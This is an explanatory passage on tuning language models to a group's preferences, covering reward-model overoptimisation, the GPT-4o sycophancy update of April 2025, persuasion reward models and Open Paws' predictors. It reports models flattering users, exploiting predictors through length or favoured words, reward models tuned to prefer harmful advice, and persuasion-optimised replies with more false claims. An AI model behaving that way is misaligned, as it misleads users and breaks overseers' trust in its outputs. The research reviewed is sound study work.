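Fine-tuning on top-scored outputs is simpler. The developer generates many answers and trains the model to imitate the ones the predictor scores highest. The training data contains no rejected answers, so the model gets no direct information about what to avoid. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation with DPO on identical pairs, using answers chosen to match a group's survey responses. DPO moved the model closer to the group's opinions in 83% of 52 comparisons. Imitation changed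 the model's manner more, and all 52 imitation-trained models became blunter, by over a point on a five-point scale.

Best-of-*n* selection leaves the model unchanged. It generates *n* answers and keeps one, which takes *n* times as much computation as generating a single answer. The extra computation hardly matters for a press release but quickly becomes substantial for a busy helpline.

### How real approval rises and then falls

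Measuring how optimisation affects real approval takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained much smaller predictors on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised against these predictors and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

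They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The real reward followed two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient α sets how quickly real reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the predictor's errors offset that rise. Both depend on the predictor and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

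For best-of-*n*, the divergence follows from *n* alone. Let *u* be the share of the reference model's answers that score below the selected one. A single random answer is equally likely to have any *u* between 0 and 1, while the best of *n* has density *nu*^(*n*−1). If no scores tie, the divergence between the two is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

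For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.3, real reward peaks where α − 2β*d* = 0, at *d* ≈ 1.67. The divergence there is 2.78, which corresponds to *n* ≈ 43.

| Answers generated (*n*) | Divergence | *d* | Real reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 180,000 | 11.10 | 3.33 | 0.00 |

The predicted score rises all the way down the table, but the organisation does about as well with five answers as with 1,000, which takes 200 times as many generations. With 180,000, it does about as well as if it had sent the first answer. A small *n* is the sensible default because no organisation knows its own α and β in advance, and 16 answers already give about 96% of the maximum.

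Reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same change in reward, so a safe limit for one method does not indicate a safe limit for the other. Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the real reward of both peaked at almost the same divergence.

DPO also has the overoptimisation problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of real reward.

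### Why fewer judgements should bring the peak forward

Part of any high score is luck. Suppose a predictor's score is the real reward *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with predicted score *s*, the average real reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in the predictor's scores varies as much as the real reward, only half of any predicted gain is real. The noise is greater when there are fewer judgements or when the judges disagree. But real reward never falls in this model of the noise, because a larger predicted gain still means a larger real gain.

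Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If the longer answer was usually better among the pairs that judges saw, the predictor may learn to always score longer answers higher. This works until the policy writes answers longer than any the judges read. A smaller set of judgements covers a narrower range of answers, so optimisation moves the policy outside that range sooner.

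Fewer judgements should lower α and raise β, and both changes make real reward peak earlier. In the example, raising β from 0.3 to 0.5 moves the peak from 43 answers to about six and reduces the best possible gain from 0.83 to 0.5.

Gao and colleagues found that more data led to higher real reward and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their predictors barely beat chance, whatever their size. An organisation with only 500 comparisons can still start well above chance by adapting a general reward model.

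A newer test gives more detail. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained predictors on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They also proved a limit on the real gain Δ, in a simplified setting where each answer's real reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

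Here σ is the spread of real rewards, *K* is the divergence allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the chance that a given answer suits a given prompt. The reasoning is that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so nobody can do better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. Divergence helps only up to about ln(*pM*), so an organisation with fewer judgements should optimise less.

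In the experiments, the highest real reward that best-of-*n* reached grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*. This formula explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise and about 95–96% when a third of them were flipped. A formula using ln *M* itself fitted almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. The close fit from 600 comparisons upwards suggests that newer models do not need 2,000 before they learn anything.

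Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak but not the *n* at which it occurs, so their results support an earlier peak for small groups only indirectly. They left tests with human judgements to future work.

### When a more accurate predictor trains a worse model

The predictor that best matches the members' held-back judgements can be the wrong one to train a policy against. Raychev and colleagues trained two kinds of predictor to compare short stories, one that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and one that answered immediately. The reasoning predictors matched the gold model more often at every size, yet the immediate ones trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. Some half-trained reasoning predictors also produced better policies than fully trained, more accurate ones.

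The gold model in this experiment also answered immediately, and the researchers had trained it the same way as the immediate predictors, so it may share quirks with them that a reader would not. A smaller follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. The experiment is therefore better evidence that accuracy can be misleading than that predictors shouldn't reason before answering.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found something similar for predictors of individual users' preferences. They used each predictor to steer a model's choice of every next word, then checked whether the combined system still ranked the user's preferred answers higher. On a summarisation dataset, the correlation between the predictor's accuracy and the combined system's accuracy was only 0.08–0.31. With one predictor that was 77% accurate,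 the combined system was 50–55% accurate, compared with 62–65% for the language models alone. Best-of-*n* should suffer less, because it scores whole answers, which is easier than scoring unfinished sentences.

Rezk and colleagues also tried showing the model relevant examples of the user's past preferences. With models of 3 billion parameters or more, this brought the output closer to what users had written than any of the reward-based methods did. They tested this on writing titles for research papers, a narrow task, but an organisation can try this method in an afternoon before it trains anything.

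### What the model learns to exploit

Length is the best-documented shortcut. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that penalising length did not stop over-optimisation in DPO and might worsen it. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

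A policy can also exploit a group's predictor by using words the group associates with its views. Animal advocates might prefer answers that say "guardian" rather than "owner", because people who write that way usually share their views. A predictor trained on a few hundred comparisons could learn to reward the word rather than the views, and a policy trained against it could then score well with weak arguments that use "guardian". *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which builds reward models for individual users, warns that limited and narrow feedback makes this kind of exploitation more likely.

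The policy can also learn to flatter the group. If members prefer hearing that their campaign is working, the predictor will reward answers that say so, whether or not it is true. Having real members judge the answers would expose excess length but may not expose flattery, because members do like it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

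Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially judged that the changes, though each had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

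OpenAI's automated tests before release looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update based on the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

This failure differed from the one in Gao and colleagues' formula, where real approval falls. The trial users seem to have approved of the model, but it was still worse by OpenAI's own standards, so predicting users' ratings more accurately would not have prevented the failure.

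### Effects on accuracy and unrelated behaviour

Tuning a model to a group's opinions can change how it behaves on subjects the group never judged. Zhao and colleagues tuned four open models to 13 American demographic groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. For each survey question, they trained the models to prefer a reply arguing for the group's most common answer. They then tested the models on trivia, multiple-choice questions and personal disputes that did not indicate the group.

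In one test, the model answered a factual question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Tuning to Democrats' judgements made all four base models abandon fewer correct answers, while tuning to Republicans' judgements did not make them more resistant. When the user instead suggested a wrong answer at the start, the choice of group made no detectable difference.

Tuning also changed how the models responded to people describing disputes in which a Reddit community had judged them in the wrong. Tuning to Democrats made three of the four base models more affirming, and tuning to Republicans made all four less affirming. Zhao and colleagues point out that this could be a moral view carried over from the survey answers rather than a greater willingness to please. They trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs may explain some of the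 results.

These tests measure whether a model keeps to a correct answer under pressure, not how much it knows. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) adapted models to individuals' tolerance for toxic language without retraining them, and reported that better adaptation can reduce fluency or retained knowledge. An organisation can easily check for lost knowledge by asking the same few hundred factual questions before and after tuning, because the answers are known and no members need to rate them. Training for persuasiveness can also make a model less accurate.

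Training a model on a trivial preference can change its answers on unrelated topics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer coastal American sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones. Both models' political answers differed considerably from the original model's, but usually in similar ways, with no clear liberal or conservative lean. The narrow training itself seems to have mattered more than which teams it favoured.

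Predictors can also generalise too broadly from their training. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), researchers fine-tuned reward models to prefer harmful advice in one narrow area. The models then preferred harmful advice in 86–97% of test pairs from other areas, while a harmless control did not show this change. The altered models lost less than 5.5 points on a standard test of reward models, so an organisation that downloads a general reward model could easily miss such a fault.

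Optimisation also makes a model's answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues adapted models from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news, using examples written by a larger model. A language model judge preferred one adapted model's summaries to human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the same model trained only on Reddit summaries. But the summaries became much less varied. The win rate may overstate the method's benefit, because a language model was judging text modelled on another language model's writing.

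### Remedies and their measured benefits

Nearly all measurements of remedies use a gold model in place of people, so the benefits with real group members could be larger or smaller.

The developer can collect new judgements on the tuned model's own answers, retrain the predictor and optimise again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) did this for four rounds, with comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each. In the first round, real reward fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence.

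Training the predictor on all the judgements so far worked best. But training it on only the latest round's judgements also gave a large improvement over the first round, so the gain did not come only from more data. Judgements that cover the kind of answers the policy now writes seem to help.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original model was safest, because a badly over-optimised model often failed to recover even with a better predictor. An organisation that can collect 500 comparisons could save half of them for judging the first tuned model's answers, although Wolf and colleagues did not test such small numbers.

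**Ensembles.** Several predictors are less likely to overrate the same answer than one is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random starting points and orderings. They combined the scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

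Suppose four predictors score a draft at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6. The average is 2, the minimum is 1, and the penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 0. A second draft that all five score at 1.5 would rank below the first on the average but above it on the minimum and the penalised score.

For best-of-*n*, ensembles improved real reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. These figures are for *n* = 12,500, where a single predictor does especially badly, so an organisation choosing among 16 drafts would probably gain less. With noisy labels, averaging alone still allowed over-optimisation, but the two more cautious rules prevented it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty (weight 0.01) to prevent over-optimisation. A single predictor needed a weight of 0.2, which greatly reduced real reward.

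*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar results with less computation by using one predictor with three separate output layers. But predictors trained on the same 500 judgements can all make the same mistake. If they all reward the word "guardian", their scores will agree and the penalty will be zero. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise notes that ensembles still leave some errors that a model can exploit.

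**Early stopping.** In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the gold model's rating of the policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. On the usual Elo scale, the version at the peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. A policy trained for equally long with an untuned predictor was rated higher than the final version, at 542. Saving the model at intervals and returning to the best version would have avoided this drop.

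Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping and did not increase the real reward at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The predictor's score keeps rising, so it cannot show when to stop training. A loss of variety in the model's answers is a useful warning that needs no human judgements. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) tracked the spread of rewards as well as their average, because over-optimised models start repeating nearly identical high-scoring sentences. To find the best stopping point, the organisation has to ask members to compare answers from several saved versions of the model.

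**Held-out members.** The last check is to have members who supplied no training data compare the final model with the original, without knowing which is which. This should catch errors specific to the predictor, such as excess length, though none of these experiments measured how much the check improves the organisation's final model. If the final model won 60% of 200 comparisons, that would be enough to show a real improvement.

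These members should not be the ones who chose among the saved versions. The version they chose won partly by chance, so their approval overstates how much other members will like it.

Held-out members may also enjoy flattery, so the organisation should ask a few experienced people to use the model at length and report anything that seems wrong. It should decide beforehand which complaints would stop the release. OpenAI had such testers in April 2025 and overruled them. It has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns, even when user trials look good.

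## When the group's approval differs from the group's goals

A model trained with a predictor that gets every one of the group's judgements right can still write texts that do nothing for the group's goals. For example, animal advocates want fewer animals to suffer, but they may give high ratings to a fierce leaflet that persuades nobody who eats meat. This problem is different from over-optimisation, which happens because the predictor gets some judgements wrong.

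An organisation can specify what it wants from a text in three ways: by asking members to judge it, measuring its effect on readers, or writing criteria for it to meet. For a leaflet about flu vaccination, a nurses' union could collect nurses' ratings or compare vaccination rates among patients who did and didn't receive the leaflet. It could also check that the leaflet gives the clinic's opening hours and doesn't exaggerate the vaccine's benefits.

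Ratings are quick to collect and can be given to any text, but measuring a text's effect can take thousands of readers. Criteria take time to write, but a language model can then check any number of drafts against them.

### Two kinds of score for animal advocates

Open Paws offers a preference model, which predicts judgements, and a performance model, which predicts effects. In a template for the automation service n8n, it describes the first as trained on animal advocates' ratings and the second as trained on how content from more than 30 organisations performed online. Users send a draft to both models and can then filter or revise it according to the scores.

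Open Paws' *Building Predictive Models for Effective Animal Advocacy* (2026) gives a different account of the preference model, in which volunteers ranked and scored texts but language models playing various roles also supplied ratings. One example prompt begins "You are a chicken in a factory farm." Others describe a middle-aged man in Ohio who eats meat and a sustainability officer at a food company. The preference model predicts an overall score across qualities such as trustworthiness, rationality and emotional impact.

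This model therefore predicts a mixture of what volunteers thought and what a language model produced when playing a chicken, a meat-eater or an executive. Nobody can check how accurately the language model plays a chicken, though an organisation could compare its output as an executive with the views of real executives.

Open Paws does not report how many volunteers gave the ratings that trained its model, how it chose them or what share of the ratings came from language models. Its founding announcement in February 2024 mentions 75 volunteers in the first week, about 40% of them AI developers. Its fundraising page, *Eliminating Speciesist Bias in AI*, describes a plan to collect feedback from over 1,000 people.

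For the performance model, Open Paws used each organisation's records to give each text a single score. On social media, shares and comments counted for more than likes. For emails to companies, a commitment in the reply counted most and opening the email least. On websites, donations and petition signatures counted most. The developers took logarithms of measures with extreme values so a few viral posts would not dominate. They also compared each text with the whole channel and with the same organisation's usual results, which lets a small organisation's best posts score well.

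These records are closer to the advocates' goals than ratings are, but they do not isolate the effect of the text. A post may do well because of its picture or the day it was published. Many of the people who see an advocacy group's posts already support it, so their shares partly measure approval, as ratings do, and some of the comments may come from angry opponents. To measure the effect of the text alone, the organisation would have to show different texts to randomly chosen people.

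Open Paws does report accuracy. It gives the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of a prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure is 0.13 for the preference model, and the models' errors range from 0.12 to 0.20. How good that is depends on how widely the real scores are spread. The share of their variation that a model explains is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{\mathrm{SD}^2}$$

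where SD is the standard deviation of the real scores. If the SD is 0.26, an error of 0.13 means that the model explains 75% of the variation. If the SD is 0.13, the model explains none of it, and giving every text the average score would do just as well. The report does not include the SD. It refers readers to the models' pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for further measures, but Open Paws' page for the long-text performance model has none.

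In one of the report's examples, an organisation has five subject lines for an email, and the preference model scores them at 0.45, 0.58, 0.72, 0.61 and 0.49. Open Paws advises choosing the line that scored 0.72 and saving the cost of an A/B test, in which the organisation would send different lines to random parts of its mailing list. Given the model's error of 0.13, and assuming that errors are independent and normally distributed, that line has about a 93% chance of really being better than the one that scored 0.45, but only about a 58% chance of being the best of the five.

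That is still much better than the 20% chance of picking the best line at random. But "best" here means best rated by volunteers and simulated judges. An A/B test would show which line gets the most people to open the email, and the preference model's training ratings contain no direct evidence about that.

The performance model's score is similarly ambiguous. In sample code on the long-text version's page, Open Paws labels the output "Advocacy alignment score", which sounds like a measure of agreement with advocates' principles. An earlier version of the page listed training data on animal liberation philosophy and advocacy strategy but didn't mention engagement records, and Open Paws later deleted that list. An organisation that downloads the model can't tell from the page whether a high score means that a text will work or that advocates would agree with it. It could find out by scoring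 a few hundred of its past emails with both models and checking which model's scores better match the recorded results.

Open Paws suggests using the models to create AI assistants for advocacy, but it reports no experiment that used either score as a training reward. It has published training conversations with ratings. In one dataset every rating lies between 0.67 and 0.75, and in *Visual QA Large*, which includes images, the ratings range from 0.60 to 0.78. Open Paws could have produced these narrow ranges by keeping only high-scoring conversations for a model to imitate. But each rating could also be an average of several, and averages tend to cluster, so the narrow ranges are weak evidence that Open Paws trained a model this way.

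### Whether insiders know what works

Members' ratings would be a reasonable substitute for measured effects if members could tell which texts work. Political campaigns provide a good test, because many people are paid to know which messages work, and researchers can measure whether a message changes voters' opinions.

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked members of the public and practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. Both groups did barely better than chance. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the practitioners did no better than the public.

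In *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024), experts did better at forecasting which interventions would strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes. Academics and practitioners both beat the public. Academics were better at spotting the interventions that would fail, and practitioners at spotting those that would work. Experts may have done better here than with campaign messages because whole interventions vary more than messages on the same issue, so the good ones are easier to recognise. A preference predictor usually has the harder task of choosing between similar drafts.

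Both studies also asked people to predict effects. A preference predictor often learns instead from people's answers about which text they like, and there is even less reason to expect those answers to match the text's effects.

The importance of this difference depends on the correlation ρ between a text's approval by members and its effect on readers. If both are normally distributed across a model's drafts, picking the draft with the highest approval out of 16 raises approval by 1.77 standard deviations on average, but raises effect by only 1.77ρ. With a ρ of 0.1, that is 0.18 standard deviations. If ρ is zero, the organisation gets texts that its members like more but that work no better. If ρ is negative, perhaps because members enjoy language that puts undecided readers off, selecting for approval makes the texts less effective on average.

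An organisation can estimate ρ by measuring the effects of some texts that its members have rated, but this takes many readers. Suppose opinions are measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for what readers thought beforehand. The organisation would then need almost 900 readers per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two texts.

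Large campaigns do run tests of this size. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements' effects differed by small but useful amounts, and common theories of persuasion were of limited use in predicting which would do best. Campaigns that can afford to test can therefore find better advertisements than they would by relying on their consultants' intuition. An organisation with 80 members would probably need to share tests with others, as the groups that gave Open Paws their records have begun to do.

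Measured effects can identify good persuaders as well as good texts. Before its main experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) put ordinary people through a four-round elimination tournament in online persuasion. Those who made it through later shifted opinions by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen people. Some of that difference may have come from the three weeks of practice the tournament gave them. An AI prompted to provide information shifted opinions by about 13 points.

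### A reward model trained on changes of opinion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a measured effect. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, most participants talked with a language model that tried to change their mind about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

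They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. They used this predictor to choose replies, not to train another model. At each turn, a language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the participant's opinion most. This is best-of-*n* selection based on opinion change instead of members' approval.

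For open models, the selection added 2.32 percentage points to the average change in opinion. It raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points, and there was no gain in one of the two experiments.

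Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models write more consistent replies, so choosing among them with the predictor helps less. If the replies' real effects have a standard deviation of σ and correlate with the predictor's scores at ρ, picking the highest-scoring of 12 replies gains about 1.63ρσ. If a model's replies vary half as much in their effects, the gain halves, however accurate the predictor is. Generating 20 replies instead of 12 only raises the multiplier from 1.63 to 1.87.

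The researchers consider their result a lower bound, because all the replies at each turn came from the same prompt. A prompt to provide facts and evidence was 2.29 points more persuasive than one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. One paragraph of instructions therefore increased persuasion about as much as a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations did for open models, and several times as much as the reward model did for the companies' models, so it makes sense for an organisation to test a few prompts before it pays for a reward model.

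Persuasion and accuracy often moved in opposite directions. Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows changes in percentage points:

| Change | Effect on opinions | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
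| Imitating the most persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Imitation made the models more accurate, but the gain in persuasiveness in the first column is too small to distinguish from zero. An organisation might expect imitation to work better, because the models copied conversations that had already changed people's minds.

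Persuasive models are probably less accurate because they make more claims. The number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and selection with the reward model added about one claim per conversation. When prompted to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, and the share rated accurate was 62% instead of 78%.

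The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims were not associated with greater persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. An organisation could therefore probably remove false claims without losing much persuasiveness, though the experiments did not test this directly. The reward model was trained only to predict change of opinion, so its training did not penalise false claims.

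Change of opinion is also only a substitute for what most organisations want. Participants gave their final ratings straight after the conversation, and in a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Participants were also paid, and people might not otherwise choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. An animal charity would also need to know whether people who changed their minds bought less meat, and whether farms then kept fewer animals. Outcomes closer to the goal are harder to measure, so there will be less data to train a predictor on.

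### Combining approval and effect

An organisation with both kinds of predictor can combine their scores in one reward:

$$R=wA+(1-w)E$$

Here *A* is predicted approval, *E* is predicted effect, and *w* is the weight on approval. Suppose Text 1 scores 0.9 on approval and 0.3 on effect, while Text 2 scores 0.6 and 0.7. Their rewards are

$$R_1=0.3+0.6w,\qquad R_2=0.7-0.1w$$

The two are equal when 0.7*w* = 0.4, so *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. The organisation sends Text 2 if the weight on approval is smaller than this, and Text 1 if it is larger.

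The number only has meaning relative to the two scales. Suppose a developer thinks the effect scores are too spread out and halves their distance from 0.5. The effects of the two texts become 0.4 and 0.6, and the choice now flips at *w* = 0.4. With equal weights, the organisation would have sent Text 2 before the change and Text 1 after it, although the texts and the members are the same. Open Paws combined logarithms, standardised scores and hand-picked weights to get its performance score, so weighting its two models equally would not give approval and effect equal influence in any useful sense.

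A better way to set the weight is to show members pairs of texts with their measured effects. A member who would send Text 2 after seeing all four scores gives approval a weight below 4/7. A few dozen pairs with different trade-offs would narrow the range and show whether members agree on the weight.

A blend also lets a large effect make up for very low approval. Suppose Text 3 contains a claim that members consider dishonest and scores 0.1 on approval and 1.0 on effect. With *w* at 0.3, Text 3 gets 0.73 and Text 2 gets 0.67, so the organisation sends the text its members object to most. It can prevent this by requiring a minimum approval of, say, 0.5 and choosing the most effective text that passes. This requires absolute ratings of each text rather than comparisons between texts.

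Fine-tuning a model on the combined score can over-optimise it against either predictor, especially an effect predictor trained on a few hundred noisy measurements. The organisation should therefore track approval and effect separately during training. If the combined score rises only because predicted effect has risen sharply, the organisation should measure the real effect on new readers before trusting the gain.

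### Criteria written by a profession

Some requirements are easier to write down than to learn from ratings. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests replies to 5,000 conversations about health against criteria that 262 physicians helped write. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is the sum of their points divided by the most points it could earn.

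For example, a reply to someone with chest pain might earn 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 5 for asking about other symptoms, and lose 8 for suggesting that they first try to rest. A reply that recommends the ambulance but also suggests resting gets 2 of the 15 possible points, or 13%. A patient might rate the same reply highly because it is calm and kind. Developers can also see from the written criteria what went wrong, which they can't see from a single approval score. They can use these rubrics in training as well as testing, and some providers accept them as graders.

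These criteria still record physicians' judgement, not patients' health. They are useful mainly because medicine has tested much of what physicians recommend. Campaigners seldom get such clear feedback. The evidence on persuasion also gives little reason to trust their rules about what works. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, two well-known strategies, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the listener's views), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Earlier research supported both strategies, so a thoughtful organisation could easily have written them into its criteria.

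Open Paws' first predictor used more than 1,000 factors from behavioural science, social psychology and marketing that might make a text persuasive. Its predictions were off by about 150%, so the developers switched to embeddings, which cut the error to about 30%. The list of factors may have been wrong, or the developers may have had too little data to fit so many.

Written criteria are therefore best for qualities that members can judge by reading a text. An animal charity could require that every factual claim has a source, that a letter to a company asks for one specific change, and that no text claims health benefits the evidence doesn't support. It could then use measured effects to choose among the drafts that meet these criteria. This would also address the problem in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, where the reward model selected for persuasion but not for accuracy.

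A model can meet every criterion on a list and still write something no member would want to send, such as a letter that is accurate, specific and insulting. The organisation can add a criterion against insults, but it will not anticipate every problem. Asking members for an overall judgement can catch problems that the criteria miss.

### Values that outcome measures leave out

Approval can be useful even when an organisation is able to measure effects, because members' approval can include values that no outcome measure captures. An advertisement that ridicules fat people might persuade some readers to try a vegan diet, but many advocates would refuse to run it even if they knew it worked, because they think some ways of getting results are wrong.

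Choosing what to measure can also settle a dispute about goals without anybody noticing. When Open Paws scored emails to companies, it gave the most weight to commitments in the replies. A promise of larger cages would count as a success on that scale. Members who want no cages at all might see the same promise as a setback, because it could make customers more comfortable about buying eggs. More data on companies' replies can't resolve this disagreement.

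Approval ratings reflect the group's values poorly when they also reflect members' guesses about what works. A member may rate a text low because it is dishonest or because they expect it to fail. Evidence from political campaigns suggests that the first reason should count much more than the second, but a single rating doesn't show which one the member had.

The organisation can instead ask its members "Would you be willing for us to send this in your name?" and "Do you think it will work?" It can use answers to the first question to set the minimum approval a text needs, though those answers don't determine what it owes the people it is trying to persuade. It can check answers to the second against the measured effects of a few dozen texts. If its members predict no better than the practitioners in Broockman and colleagues' study, it can drop the second question.

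## Applying a group's predictor to closed models

An organisation can't run its own training on a closed model, because the provider keeps the weights. It can pay the provider to tune the model, use its predictor to choose among the model's answers, or turn its members' judgements into written instructions. If none of these is enough, it can switch to an open model. It can also publish text in the hope that developers will train later models on it.

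| Route | What the organisation supplies | What changes | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the provider | Prompts and a grader, or preference pairs | A private copy of the closed model | Which models and graders it accepts, and when the tuned model expires |
| Selecting answers | A predictor | Which answer people see | The price and the range of answers |
| Written instructions | A few comparisons | The prompt | How closely the model follows instructions |
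| Open weights | A predictor and computing power | A different model | Its terms, if the training data include its model's outputs |
| Publishing | Text | Possibly future models | Whether to train on the text at all |

### Fine-tuning by the provider

In OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts and a *grader*, which is a rule or model that scores answers. OpenAI then runs the reinforcement learning, with the grader's score as the reward, and the customer uses the tuned model through OpenAI's ordinary service.

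OpenAI's *Graders* describes several kinds of grader. Some compare the answer with a reference text. A Python grader runs the customer's own code, and a model grader is an OpenAI model with scoring instructions in its prompt. Customers can also combine graders in a formula.

None of these lets an organisation use an ordinary reward model. A model grader has to be one of nine OpenAI models. Python code has to be smaller than 256 kB and has no network access, so it can't send answers to a predictor on another computer. A reward model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 GB, nearly 8,000 times the limit. A list of 10,000 words with a weight for each would fit, but a policy could easily exploit it by repeating words that animal advocates like, such as "guardian".

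The organisation therefore has to restate its members' preferences as a rubric for an OpenAI model. OpenAI recommends checking that the grader ranks answers in the same order as human experts. A nurses' union could test both the rubric and its own predictor on comparisons it held back from training. If the predictor matches members' choices on 68% of pairs and the rubric on only 60%, the rubric loses nearly half of the predictor's advantage over guessing, which would match 50%.

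DPO avoids this limit. The organisation can label pairs of answers with its predictor on its own computer and upload only the labelled pairs, so the provider never has to run the predictor. OpenAI has offered DPO. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, added it for the GPT-4.1 family in 2025, as Alicia Frame announced in *June Fine-Tuning Updates*. But the pairs are fixed before training starts, so the predictor never scores the answers the model learns to write.

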